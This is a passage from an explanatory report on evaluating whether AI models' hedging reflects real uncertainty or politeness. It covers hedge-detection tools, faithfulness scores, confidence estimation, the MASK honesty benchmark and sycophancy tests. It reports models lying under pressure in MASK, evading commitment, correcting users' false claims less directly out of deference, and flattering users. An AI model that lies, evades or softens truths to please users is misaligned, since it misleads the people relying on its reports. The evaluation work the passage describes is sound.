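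| Roadrunner-Hedge | Spoken stories | 5,508 lines | Presence of a hedge |
| Brexit Blog Corpus | Political blogs | 1,682 utterances | Both, for whole utterances |

FactBank and CommitmentBank rate how committed a writer is to a claim, which is closer to what an honesty score should measure, but they don't label tact either.

None of these corpora record how sure the speakers were, but psychologists have measured this in experiments. Paige and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which people answering trivia questions expressed more doubt, and took longer to answer, when they felt less sure that they knew the answer. How sure they felt predicted well whether they could later pick the right answer from a list. Evaluators who want more than an annotator's impression of doubt will have to build their own corpus, which they can do for a model by recording its confidence alongside each reply.

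### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

A word list is the cheapest tool, and anyone can check what it counted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, built a careful one to study how models explain their verdicts on everyday moral disputes. Their score is

net stance = (confidence markers − hedges) / words × 100

The confidence markers include "clearly" and "definitely", and the hedges include "might", "could", "seems" and "possibly". A marker doesn't count if "not", "never" or another negation appears within the three words before it. The hedge list excludes "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" because none of the 200 uses that were read was a hedge; "Your reaction is reasonable", for example, is a firm verdict in this setting.

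The business-plan reply has 22 words and two hedges on that list, "might" and "possibly", so it scores −9.1. Only "possibly" weakens the claim about double counting. If the model had added "I hope this helps, and good luck with the launch!", the score would have moved to −6.3, because the reply would have ten more words and the same two hedges. It would seem more confident even though its claims hadn't changed. A rate per 100 words therefore reflects register as well as commitment, and a rate per claim would be safer.

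Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and can use the words around a marker. Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy as F1, which combines precision (the share of a tool's detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row, because the texts and units differ between rows.

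| Test | Rules alone | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2010, biology sentences | | 86.4 | |
| CoNLL-2010, Wikipedia sentences | | 60.2 | |
| Peer tutoring | 67.6 | 70.6 (BERT), 79.0 (rules plus learned features) | |
| Roadrunner-Hedge | | 90.8 (BERT) | 51.0 to 71.2 (GPT-4o) |

BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, did worse on the tutoring data than a system that learned when to trust the output of hand-written rules. The word "would" illustrates why that combination worked. When Raphalen and colleagues added "would" to their rules, the rules performed worse, because sentences like "I would kill you!" are not hedges. In the learned system, though, "would" became one of the most useful clues. That system also picked up coincidental patterns in the data, such as treating "nine" and "four" as signs of an apology.

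Over 90% of the clauses in the tutoring study contain no hedge, so a tool that labelled every clause "not hedged" would find no hedges but still have a weighted F1 of about 87 across all four classes. The figures in the table are for the three hedge classes only. Systems that relied on sentence embeddings, which place sentences of similar meaning close together, scored below 40, probably because "I think you should add 5" means nearly the same as "You should add 5".

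The Roadrunner figures for GPT-4o date from 2024 and are now out of date. They also partly measured whether the model could guess the researchers' conventions. A general request for hedges gives no reason to count "springy" as one, and adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the model's best score from 53.6 to 71.2. Even then, precision was 61%, so about four in ten of its detections were wrong by the researchers' definition. With the same examples, the score fell to 61.6 when GPT-4o tagged every word instead of listing the hedges.

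More recent results from neighbouring tasks are mixed. In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the politeness of short conversations from 1 to 5. Their typical error was between 0.8 and 1.0 points, which is large for such a short scale. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini to sort free-form advice by whom it blamed. The model's agreement with two human raters was only .36 and .47 (kappa), while the humans agreed with each other at .59. It found "no verdict" in 40% of the replies, compared with 15–19% for the humans. The researchers suspect that it treated hedged or advisory replies as abstentions. If so, a similar tool might report that the business-plan reply contains no criticism. Agreement was much better, between .79 and .90, on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator.

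Politeness classifiers can also be unreliable on new material. The best one from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, when trained on Wikipedia requests, was 84% accurate on Wikipedia but only 68% accurate on Stack Exchange, where people scored 81%. They tested it only on the most and least polite quarters of the requests. In the middle half, all five annotators rarely agreed even on whether a request was polite. Chatbots' replies probably vary less in politeness than strangers' requests, so many may fall in a range where nobody has tested the classifier.

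### Words that are only sometimes hedges

"May" and "could" are on almost every list of hedges. "The table could be wrong" expresses doubt, but "You could add a column for customer numbers" makes a suggestion, and "You may share this draft with investors" gives permission. Chatbots give a lot of advice, so counting every "may" and "could" as a hedge will overstate how much they hedge.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, ran into this problem when studying how well nine models defend their answers to moral dilemmas. Each model faced critical questions about its own argument. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also scored all the answers, including their own. The researchers counted words such as "might", "may", "could", "perhaps" and "seems". About 97% of the defences contained at least one, so the presence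 of these words alone is nearly useless as a sign of doubt. Their rate was more informative, at 1.34 per 100 words in defences that gave poor grounds for their claims and 0.88 in the others.

Henselmans and colleagues call their count an upper bound on hedging because it includes "may" for permission and "could" for ability. They see no reason for those uses to be more common in weak defences, but a model that lists other things a person could do instead of defending its choice would plausibly use "could" more often and also give weaker grounds. The count is also an upper bound only for the words on its list. The list omits "probably" and "likely", so the true amount of hedging might be higher or lower than the count.

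"Certain" causes the opposite error. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, applied a keyword list to interviews with the investor Ray Dalio. The list flagged 547 of his sentences as highly certain, but a language model labelled 135 of them hedged and 88 neutral. One of these 223 sentences contains "never absolutely totally confident", in which the list had counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. Another mentions "a certain body", where "certain" just means "particular". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's negation rule would have discarded "absolutely" in the first example, but it wouldn't have recorded Dalio's doubt.

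Chen had no human labels to show which tool was right. The model is clearly right about these two sentences, but it also labelled a sentence hedged because Dalio called his measures "sort of clear". "Sort of" is a propositional hedge there, so it is weak evidence of how sure Dalio was. A prompt that asks only whether a sentence is "hedged" will mix propositional hedges with those that show the speaker's uncertainty, so an evaluator who needs to separate them has to define both.

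The same overcounting occurs with politeness. In the politeness part of T-FIX, a model explained its politeness ratings, and a second model, usually GPT-5-mini, broke each explanation into claims and judged whether they matched experts' criteria. Psychologists then reviewed 10 to 20 examples. They agreed with the second model about "thank you" and "please", but found that it often gave too much credit to claims that "I think", "maybe" or "could you" made something polite. It also gave full credit to a claim that "we" conveyed solidarity when the word referred to an institution.

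Havaldar and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the number of examples is small. Their separate accuracy check could easily miss such an error. Annotators rated the model's judgments in the politeness data 91% accurate on average, but a tool can reach that figure and still misjudge hedges if most of the material is easier cases like "thank you". This bias would badly damage an honesty evaluation, because a grader that treats every "maybe" as courtesy would excuse both a model reporting real doubt and one hiding its confidence.

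### Results that depend on the scoring rule

Even with a list of the right words, an evaluator can reach a wrong conclusion by counting or combining them badly. Chen's main result is an example, perhaps for a reason Chen doesn't discuss. The study covers 85 interviews with Dalio, the investor Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. For each month, Chen compared how negative a speaker's language was with how certain and how hedged it was, first by counting keywords and then by having a language model classify all 32,625 sentences. The table shows how certainty and hedging correlated with negativity.

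| Speaker | Certainty, keywords | Certainty, model | Hedging, keywords | Hedging, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio | .85 | .21 | .87 | .30 |
| Wood | .73 | −.51 | .80 | .68 |
| Rogoff | .92 | .06 | .88 | .88 |
| Zeihan | .93 | −.22 | .88 | .72 |

The keyword count rated all four speakers as more certain in months when they were more pessimistic. When the model did the classifying, that correlation weakened for Dalio and Rogoff and reversed for Wood and Zeihan, though none of the four new correlations was statistically significant. Two established word lists showed the same pattern as Chen's own list. Chen concludes that speakers use more emphatic words on grave subjects, whether or not they are sure.

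The keyword columns contain a clue that something else may be involved, since pessimistic months were also the most hedged months. It is odd for speakers to become much more certain and much more hedged together. The published formula for a month's keyword score is

score = count × 30,000 × N / L

where N is the number of interviews that month and L is their total length in characters. Dividing the count by L already gives a rate, and multiplying by N then inflates it in busy months. Suppose every interview is 30,000 characters long and has ten emphatic words. A month with one interview scores 10 and a month with five scores 50, although the speaker talked in exactly the same way. The formula inflates the negative, emphatic and hedging scores alike, so they would rise and fall together even if they were unrelated. The model's scores are shares of sentences and don't have this problem. If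 Chen's calculation followed the printed formula, some of the difference between the two methods comes from the arithmetic. The misread sentences are still good evidence against keyword lists, but the change in the correlations is weaker evidence than it looks.

The model's results suggest that pessimistic months contain more hedging, but they don't show that speakers hedged their pessimistic sentences. Chen also ran two models on ten samples of 100 sentences and found that negative sentences were no more likely than others to be hedged (correlations of about .01), though they were slightly more likely to be emphatic. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model hedges its criticism should therefore measure hedging in the criticism itself, rather than compare the average negativity of whole replies with their average hedging.

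The choice of threshold can affect results as much as the choice of formula. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards its answer, to see how often the model took a side early. They searched each trace for the first phrase that revealed a verdict and counted the verdict as early if the phrase fell in the first 15% of the trace. Only 8.9% of traces qualified. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether the model had taken a side before weighing both, the figure was 58.3%. The gap may suggest that searching for phrases misses most early verdicts, but the phrase count also depends on the 15% cutoff.

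But the two measures also covered different stretches of text. Many traces open with a long summary of the story, which is unlikely to contain a verdict. Gemini was told to ignore the summary and look at the first third of the analysis. When the researchers applied those limits to the phrase search, it found early verdicts in 58.2% of traces. Suppose a trace has 300 words of summary followed by 300 of analysis, and the first verdict phrase is at word 380. That is 63% of the way through the whole trace, past the 15% limit, but only 27% of the way through the analysis, so it counts as early under Gemini's limits. The researchers changed the threshold and the span together, so their figures don't show which change mattered more.

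The two methods may have picked out different traces even though their totals are nearly identical. With these percentages, they could overlap on anywhere from about 17% to 58% of all traces. Gemini's labels have better support, since they matched human labels on 87% of a sample of 99 traces (kappa .71). One reason not to mistake hedging for open-mindedness is that QwQ-32B, the model in the study that hedged most in its reasoning, also took sides early most often and was the least likely to check its conclusions seriously.

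### Choosing a tool and testing it

The evaluator should first write down what the tool has to find. For an honesty score, that is usually every hedge that weakens one of the model's claims, along with the claim itself. Hedge counts and politeness scores don't identify these pairs. Before running the tool, the evaluator should also remove text that isn't the model's own, such as passages quoted from the user. Chen found that an earlier analysis of subtitles was distorted because it hadn't separated out the interviewers' questions, which are full of hedges.

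The next step is to draw a random sample of the replies under evaluation, including replies in which a word list finds nothing, to show what the list misses. Two people should label the sample by the scheme for claims and markers before they see any tool's output. The sample must contain plenty of hedges. If a tool finds 85 out of 100 hedges, its true recall is probably between 77% and 91%. In the tutoring data, about 8% of clauses contain a hedge, so at that rate 100 hedges would require nearly 1,200 clauses. Chatbots may well hedge more often, and a quick count on a few dozen replies will show how large the sample needs to be.

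The evaluator can then compare several tools on the same sample. A reasonable first candidate uses a broad word list to find possible hedges, then prompts a model with the user's message and the whole reply to decide which ones weaken a claim. The prompt can include the definitions from Ulinski and Hirschberg's hedge dictionary, along with examples of "could" and "may" used for suggestions and permissions. A fine-tuned classifier is worth training if there are thousands of labelled replies and the same kind of evaluation will run many times. The comparison should also include the word list on its own, since a more complex tool is only worth using if it performs better.

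To choose between tools, the evaluator should calculate precision and recall separately for each model, each common marker, and warm and blunt replies, because overall accuracy can hide differences between these groups. Suppose models A and B each hedge 40 claims per 100 replies, but A also makes 10 suggestions with "could" and B makes 50. A list that counts every "could" will find 50 hedges for A and 90 for B, so B will seem to hedge 80% more. In the labelled sample, 40 of A's 50 hits are real hedges, but only 40 of B's 90 are. The evaluator can use those shares to correct the counts, as long as the list misses few real hedges.

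Disagreements between the tool and the annotators are worth rechecking, because the annotators are sometimes wrong. Paige and colleagues used their best systems' errors to find mistakes in their own labels. An annotator who doesn't know which label came from the tool should make any corrections, following the written scheme.

After adjusting the list or the prompt, the evaluator needs a second labelled sample to test the final version, since the first will overstate its accuracy. If the result depends on a threshold or a choice of text span, the evaluator should report the result under at least one reasonable alternative. The evaluator also needs a new labelled sample for each new version of the model under evaluation, because a change in style can change the tool's error rate even if the model's honesty stays the same.

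## Comparing what a model says with how confident it is

A tool that finds "possibly" in a reply shows that the model weakened a claim, but a weak claim is honest if the model is unsure. To judge honesty, an evaluator estimates how confident the model is and how firmly the reply states the claim, then compares the two. The comparison is a simple subtraction, but the estimates are harder to make, and politeness can distort both.

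### The faithfulness formula

The approach comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They split a reply into claims, give each claim a decisiveness and a confidence between 0 and 1, and calculate

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

A reply scores 1 if the firmness of every claim matches the model's confidence in it. The score drops if the model hedges a claim it is sure of or flatly states one it is unsure of. The score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so it measures honesty, not accuracy.

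Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim after seeing only the question and the reply. Yona and colleagues had Gemini Ultra, a Google model, estimate this probability. To check its estimates, they rewrote 100 answers with phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the estimates with a survey of how people interpret those phrases. To measure confidence, they asked the model being evaluated the same question 20 more times and counted the share of answers that didn't contradict the first.

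They tested GPT and Gemini models on short factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even on questions where their answers kept changing. When told to express uncertainty, they hedged more, but their hedges tracked their confidence only weakly. To compare models fairly, the researchers used a version of the score that gives every level of confidence equal weight. A model that always answers without hedging gets .5. The models scored between .52 and .57 with the ordinary prompt, and the best result with any prompt was .70.

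A model could score higher than .70 while ignoring its confidence. If it gave every answer a decisiveness of .5, its average gap would be .25 and its score .75, higher than that of any model in the study. An evaluator therefore needs to check whether a model hedges less when it is more confident, as well as how large the gaps are. *MetaFaith* (2025), a follow-up, also reports the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which would reveal a model that hedged every answer equally.

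### Ways to estimate confidence

Repeated sampling is the most common way to measure a model's confidence. For the business plan, an evaluator could ask "Does any customer appear more than once in this table?" in 20 fresh conversations. If 18 of the answers are yes, the model's confidence is .90, with a 95% interval from about .70 to .97. Using 100 conversations would narrow the interval to between .83 and .94 but take five times as much compute.

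The question used to measure a model's confidence has to be neutral. Yona and colleagues resampled answers to the original question, which works for trivia. But if a user's message makes the model polite, 20 resampled replies to that message will all be polite, and the evaluator will mistake their politeness for doubt.

Consistency can also overstate confidence. A model that assigns a 60% probability to double counting might answer yes every time, because yes is its best guess. The scoring rule counts "I think he was born in 1961" as agreeing with "1961", so 20 hesitant answers that all give 1961 would produce a confidence of 1.

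Token probabilities can show a model's confidence from a single run. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If the evaluator asks a yes-or-no question, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" give the confidence. But many companies don't reveal these probabilities, and they are harder to interpret in longer answers. A model may be sure about an error but undecided between calling it "duplicated" and "counted twice", which lowers the probability of either wording.

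The cheapest method is to ask the model for a percentage. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared it with the others on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, using 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed by resampling and then by hedges, with stated percentages last. The models favoured multiples of five. Their stated confidence was sometimes below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess would do as well. In a smaller check with free-form answers, hedges did better than token probabilities, with calibration errors of .490 and .537. (The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so both results are poor.)

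Asking a model for a confidence score can also change how committed it is to its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes attempts to talk models out of their answers, with and without a request for a confidence score from 0 to 5. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the request made the model easier to persuade on average.

These comparisons rank methods by how well they predict correct answers, but an evaluator of honesty needs to know how confident the model is, whether or not that confidence is justified. A model can be sincerely overconfident, and a method that measured its confidence perfectly would then look badly calibrated. Since there is no direct way to check whether a method measures the model's confidence accurately, using two methods is sensible. If resampling gives 90% and the stated figure is 60%, the evaluator should report both and withhold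 any verdict that depends on which figure is used.

### Turning hedges into numbers

Yona and colleagues checked their scoring of decisiveness against a survey of only 18 phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, considered that too few. They had four chatbots write answers with many kinds of hedge, and crowdworkers rated the confidence of 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100. A small model trained on some of the ratings predicted the rest with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 17 for Yona and colleagues' scoring prompt run on GPT-5.

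The comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on ratings from the same pool of raters used in the test. Tao and colleagues also discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each confidence level, and kept only the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. This removed careless workers' ratings but also some real disagreement, so the small model may do less well with readers who interpret hedges unusually.

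They also measured how well chatbots' hedges predict correct answers. On a set of hard factual questions, telling GPT-5-mini to hedge when unsure cut its calibration error from .48 to .34, but asking it to state its confidence as a number cut the error further, to .29. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the instruction to hedge cut the error from .30 to .19, while asking for a number raised it to about .45. So whether words or numbers are the better guide depends on the model.

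Terranova and colleagues argue that a hedge should be treated as a range of confidence rather than a single value. For each language they studied, they asked ten native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 answers conveyed. The average range in English was .23 wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than most other groups, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. A table that converts hedges to confidence values for English would therefore be inaccurate for replies in other languages.

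Decisiveness also depends on whether readers notice the claim. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 crowdworkers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading chatbots' replies to them. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after replies that corrected the error only indirectly, and 46.7% of the time after replies that said outright it was wrong. Replies of this kind averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the correction. An evaluator who scores only the correcting sentence will overestimate what users learn.

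### The business plan in numbers

The model is 90% confident that the double counting occurred. French adults who took "possibly" as a sign of doubt gave it a probability of about .57, while those who took it as a tactful way to announce something grave gave it .74.

| Reading of "possibly" | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap | Faithfulness of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As doubt | .57 | .90 | .33 | .67 |
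| As tact | .74 | .90 | .16 | .84 |

The tactful reading halves the gap but doesn't close it. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how precise the estimates are. If each reading had the average English width of .23, someone who heard doubt would accept anything from about .46 to .68, and someone who heard tact would accept .63 to .85. Neither range reaches .90, but if that figure comes from only 20 samples, the true one could be as low as .70, which is above the doubtful range but inside the tactful one. The evaluator can then say that the model understated its confidence to users who hear doubt, but needs more samples to say the same about users who hear tact.

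These human values only illustrate the method, because a founder reading a chatbot's comment on a spreadsheet may interpret "possibly" differently from someone imagining a doctor's news. They also describe what listeners thought the doctor believed, whereas decisiveness is the probability readers themselves give to the claim. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The average was 42%, which would make the gap .48 instead. For a real evaluation, people similar to the model's users should read whole replies and say how likely they think each claim is.

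The formula also needs two adjustments before an evaluator can use it to study politeness. First, it drops the sign of the gap, so a model that understates bad news scores the same as one that exaggerates it by the same amount. The signed gap here is −.33 or −.16, and a pattern of negative gaps for criticism and positive ones for praise would suggest flattery. Second, averaging can hide the gap on an important claim. If the reply contained nine more claims that the model stated flatly and was sure of, its faithfulness would rise from .67 to .97, but the user would be no better informed about the error. Reporting the gap for each important claim is safer.

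Ulmer and colleagues have a more basic objection. They reviewed 53 papers on how language models express uncertainty and found that most rely on simple prompts and ask only for numbers. They argue that people also choose hedges to suit the listener's status, the stakes, and how much blame they would take for being wrong. A score that compares hedges only with probabilities counts these adjustments as errors.

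The objection applies more to how researchers have measured decisiveness than to Yona and colleagues' definition of it. Under that definition, decisiveness depends on what a reader would conclude from the question and the reply together, and a reader can allow for tact. Researchers can't account for tact with a table of phrases, or with a judge they have checked only against such a table. But if users recognise the tact and still put the model's confidence at .74, they are underestimating it, and the hedge's social purpose doesn't excuse that gap.

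### Whether models have their own scale

The probabilities that people attach to hedging words may be the wrong place to start. A model might use "possibly" for claims it is 90% sure of and "likely" for claims it is 95% sure of. Its hedges would then be informative to anyone who had learned how it uses them.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) looks for such habits by measuring marker confidence, which is how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase. On one set of questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, giving the phrase a marker confidence of 64.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 79%. The researchers calculated marker confidence for seven models on seven datasets. On new questions from the same dataset, a phrase's marker confidence differed from the model's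 actual accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. On other datasets the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points when they asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

Marker confidence mostly followed the difficulty of the questions. The same phrase had a high marker confidence on easy datasets and a low one on hard datasets, as if the model kept using the same words while its accuracy changed. The ranking of the phrases also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only .21.

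Marker confidence measures accuracy, so it can't show whether a model reports its own state faithfully. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, replaced accuracy with the model's confidence, estimated by resampling. Using 11 datasets, they told 13 models to hedge when unsure, then averaged each model's confidence in the sentences containing each marker. These averages predicted the model's confidence on new questions with an error of .08 to .16 on the same dataset and .12 to .29 on other datasets.

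The errors can be small even when a model's hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but its average confidence was nearly the same for each phrase. If a model is about .9 confident both when it says "possibly" and when it says "very likely", predicting .9 every time will be accurate regardless of which phrase it used.

For most models, the correlations between the order of phrases in one dataset and the order in another fell sharply when Liu and Cohan stopped counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. With it included, the models had seemed to keep their phrases in a consistent order.

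| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .86 | .39 |
| Qwen3-32B | .88 | .27 |
| Qwen3-4B | .79 | .47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .46 | .18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | .77 | .78 |

In most of these models, then, the presence of a hedge is a more reliable sign of lower confidence than the choice of hedge. An evaluator shouldn't infer much from a model writing "possibly" instead of "probably", or assume that a hedge signals the same level of confidence about a business plan as it does in an answer to a trivia question.

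A model's reply isn't made honest by using hedging words consistently if the model gives them its own meanings. If a model always wrote "possibly" when it was 90% confident there was an error, an evaluator could learn to decode the word, but the user would still think an error much less likely than the model does. The consistency would help with diagnosis, because it would show that the hedge was a habit of vocabulary and not a response to this user.

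### MASK and statements made under pressure

Faithfulness scores are suited to claims that a model states too weakly or too strongly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) studies a cruder failure, in which a model says the opposite of what it believes. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable statement with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to lie about it, such as a request to write a press release for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Separately, the evaluator asks the model about the statement three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no statements adds two indirect questions to check whether its answers are consistent.

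A language model then identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares them. If the pressured answer contradicts the neutral one, the pipeline records a lie. If the neutral answers conflict with each other, it records no belief and therefore no lie. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the neutral answer with the truth. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

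MASK counts a reply as an answer only if the model commits to a claim with a definite phrase such as "all scientific evidence indicates", rather than "some people say". Ren and colleagues record noncommittal replies as evasions, not lies. Their headline honesty score is the share of examples on which the model didn't lie, so evasive replies count as much as honest ones. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting honest replies and lies, and it combines evasions, refusals and cases with no consistent belief.

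| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied at nearly the same rate, but Claude told the truth more than twice as often. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B lied least of all the models tested, mainly because it rarely gave a clear answer or held a consistent belief. These models are now old, but the problem with a single score remains, so an evaluator should report all three columns.

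MASK's pipeline would probably record "some customers are possibly counted twice" as evasive, and so miss the understatement. It would catch a model that called the table correct while believing otherwise. MASK excludes lies of omission, so it wouldn't penalise a reply that praised the plan and didn't mention the table. But an evaluation of politeness needs MASK's central idea, which is to compare a neutral answer with one given under pressure. In that evaluation, the pressure would come from the user's feelings instead of an employer's interests.

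Later work has found weaknesses in both the prompts and the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that models take MASK's scenarios seriously. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if writing fiction. When asked who was likely to send such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. If the model treats the scenario as a story, a false statement in it isn't clearly a lie. An evaluation of politeness can avoid this problem fairly easily, because people do ask chatbots about their business plans.

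Smith and colleagues' other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Its answer is then sincere even though it contradicts the one it gave to a neutral prompt. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that they think it had accepted the claim. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that supply new evidence, but prompts that invite flattery often supply evidence too. For example, a user who writes "I've checked these figures three times" invites tact and also gives the model some reason to think the table is right.

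The labels for noncommittal replies are also disputed. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a lie detector on MASK and found 13 false alarms among the examples that ask a model to continue a user's draft. In 11 of them, MASK's judge had recorded no commitment because the model was continuing a draft that already contained the falsehood, while the detector counted continuing the claim as asserting it. An evaluator can record such cases without choosing between the two verdicts by listing accepted premises separately and naming the user as their source.

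How a score counts evasive replies also affects claims of improvement. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B raised its MASK honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%. In the original MASK results, the model was explicitly honest only 24.7% of the time but avoided lying 55.1% of the time. The starting score of 53.6% is close to the second figure, so it probably counts evasive replies as honest, and some of the gain could come from more evasion. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a game of deception and claims there is no reliable link between them. Success in the game also depends on skill, so this is only weak evidence against MASK.

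### Varying who is embarrassed

None of these measures shows why a model understated its confidence. To test whether face-work is the reason, an evaluator would hold the fact and the model's confidence fixed, change who the fact embarrasses, and see whether the hedging changes.

For the business plan, the evaluator can extend the comparison between the user's table and a stranger's by adding a version in which the table came from an automatic export. The request should be the same in every version. The user and the stranger should have similar jobs and experience, because a model might reasonably be more confident in an accountant's table than in a student's. The user's aims should also stay the same, because someone checking a competitor's table may want to find faults, and a sycophantic model would then state them more firmly.

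The evaluator also has to check that the model's confidence stays the same. One way is to ask a plain yes-or-no question about duplicates in each version and compare the token probabilities or the resampled answers. If confidence is .90 in every version, extra hedging about the user's table is probably politeness. If confidence is lower for the user's table, the result is ambiguous, because the table being the user's may have changed the model's opinion, or politeness may have affected the yes-or-no answer as well.

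As a control, the evaluator would repeat the versions with a table that has no errors and see how firmly the model says so. If the model still hedges more when the table is the user's, the extra hedging isn't softened criticism, and the evaluator should subtract it from the extra hedging measured with the flawed table.

If a model writes "possibly" in 60% of replies about the user's table and 40% of those about a stranger's, the test needs about 100 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator also needs many different tables, since replies about one table show only how the model treats that table.

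Nobody seems to have run the whole test, but several studies include parts of it. *Pushback in a Haystack* comes closest. It put false statements from academic tests into requests to seven models in five languages. It attributed the same statement to the user's own research, a colleague, a friend, a textbook or the internet, depending on whether the user was a professor or a student. Models corrected the statement less directly when its source had more authority. But the source's authority changed together with how embarrassing a correction would be, and the study didn't measure the models' confidence for each source. The models also challenged statements from a textbook less often than those from a friend, which suggests that concern for face isn't the whole explanation, since a textbook can't be embarrassed.

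Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, controlled the speaker's opinion more tightly. They gave models the polite-speech scenarios of Yoon and colleagues, which state how many stars the speaker thinks a cake or poem deserves, so a model that chooses "not amazing" for a one-star cake can't be expressing doubt. The researchers varied the speaker's goal, and instructions to be kind or informative changed the models' choices more than they change people's. This shows that models can soften an opinion they have no doubt about when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted when a user's feelings are at stake.

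Other studies vary or measure something about the user without holding a fact constant. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) changes the user's emotional state and counts hedges with a word list, but it uses posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, so many of the posts don't involve a fact the model could be sure of. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used models' internal activity to estimate their impressions of real users' competence, and found more hedging when the estimated impression was low. Those users may also have asked vaguer questions, which would justify more hedging.

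*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the severity of news affects a model's wording. It gave nine models sets of probabilities and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same probabilities described a flood, a cancer, a drug reaction, a bet, a restaurant recommendation or a sighting of the northern lights. If models softened grave news, they should have chosen weaker phrases for cancer than for restaurants. Context changed many models' choices, but not in any consistent direction as the stakes rose. GPT-5.4, the best performer, matched phrases to probabilities almost perfectly and was barely affected by context. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, whereas softening bad news would lead them to understate it.

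This counts against the idea that serious subjects by themselves make models hedge, at least when the models must pick from a list. We can learn little from it about face-work, because nobody in the prompts had made a mistake and the models replied with only the chosen phrases. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also describe work by Jackson and colleagues (2025), in which models were less likely to explain a probability at all when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Models may therefore say less when the news is grave, which a study of their choice of phrase can't detect.

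## When politeness is scored as sycophancy

A model that softens bad news about a user's work may be flattering the user or giving an honest judgment kindly. An evaluator who treats softening as the fault will mark the model down in both cases. Tests of social sycophancy, which is excessive protection of the user's self-image, are prone to this error because their criteria include kind or tentative wording as well as unwarranted agreement.

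### What ELEPHANT measures

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a widely used test of this kind on Goffman's idea of face. By their definition, a model is sycophantic if it affirms users too readily, which protects positive face, or avoids challenging them, which protects negative face. They measure four behaviours:

- validation, which is endorsing the user's feelings or perspective
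- indirectness, which is making suggestions in place of clear guidance
- framing, which is accepting a doubtful premise in the user's message
- moral sycophancy, which is siding with the user in a conflict whichever side the user is on

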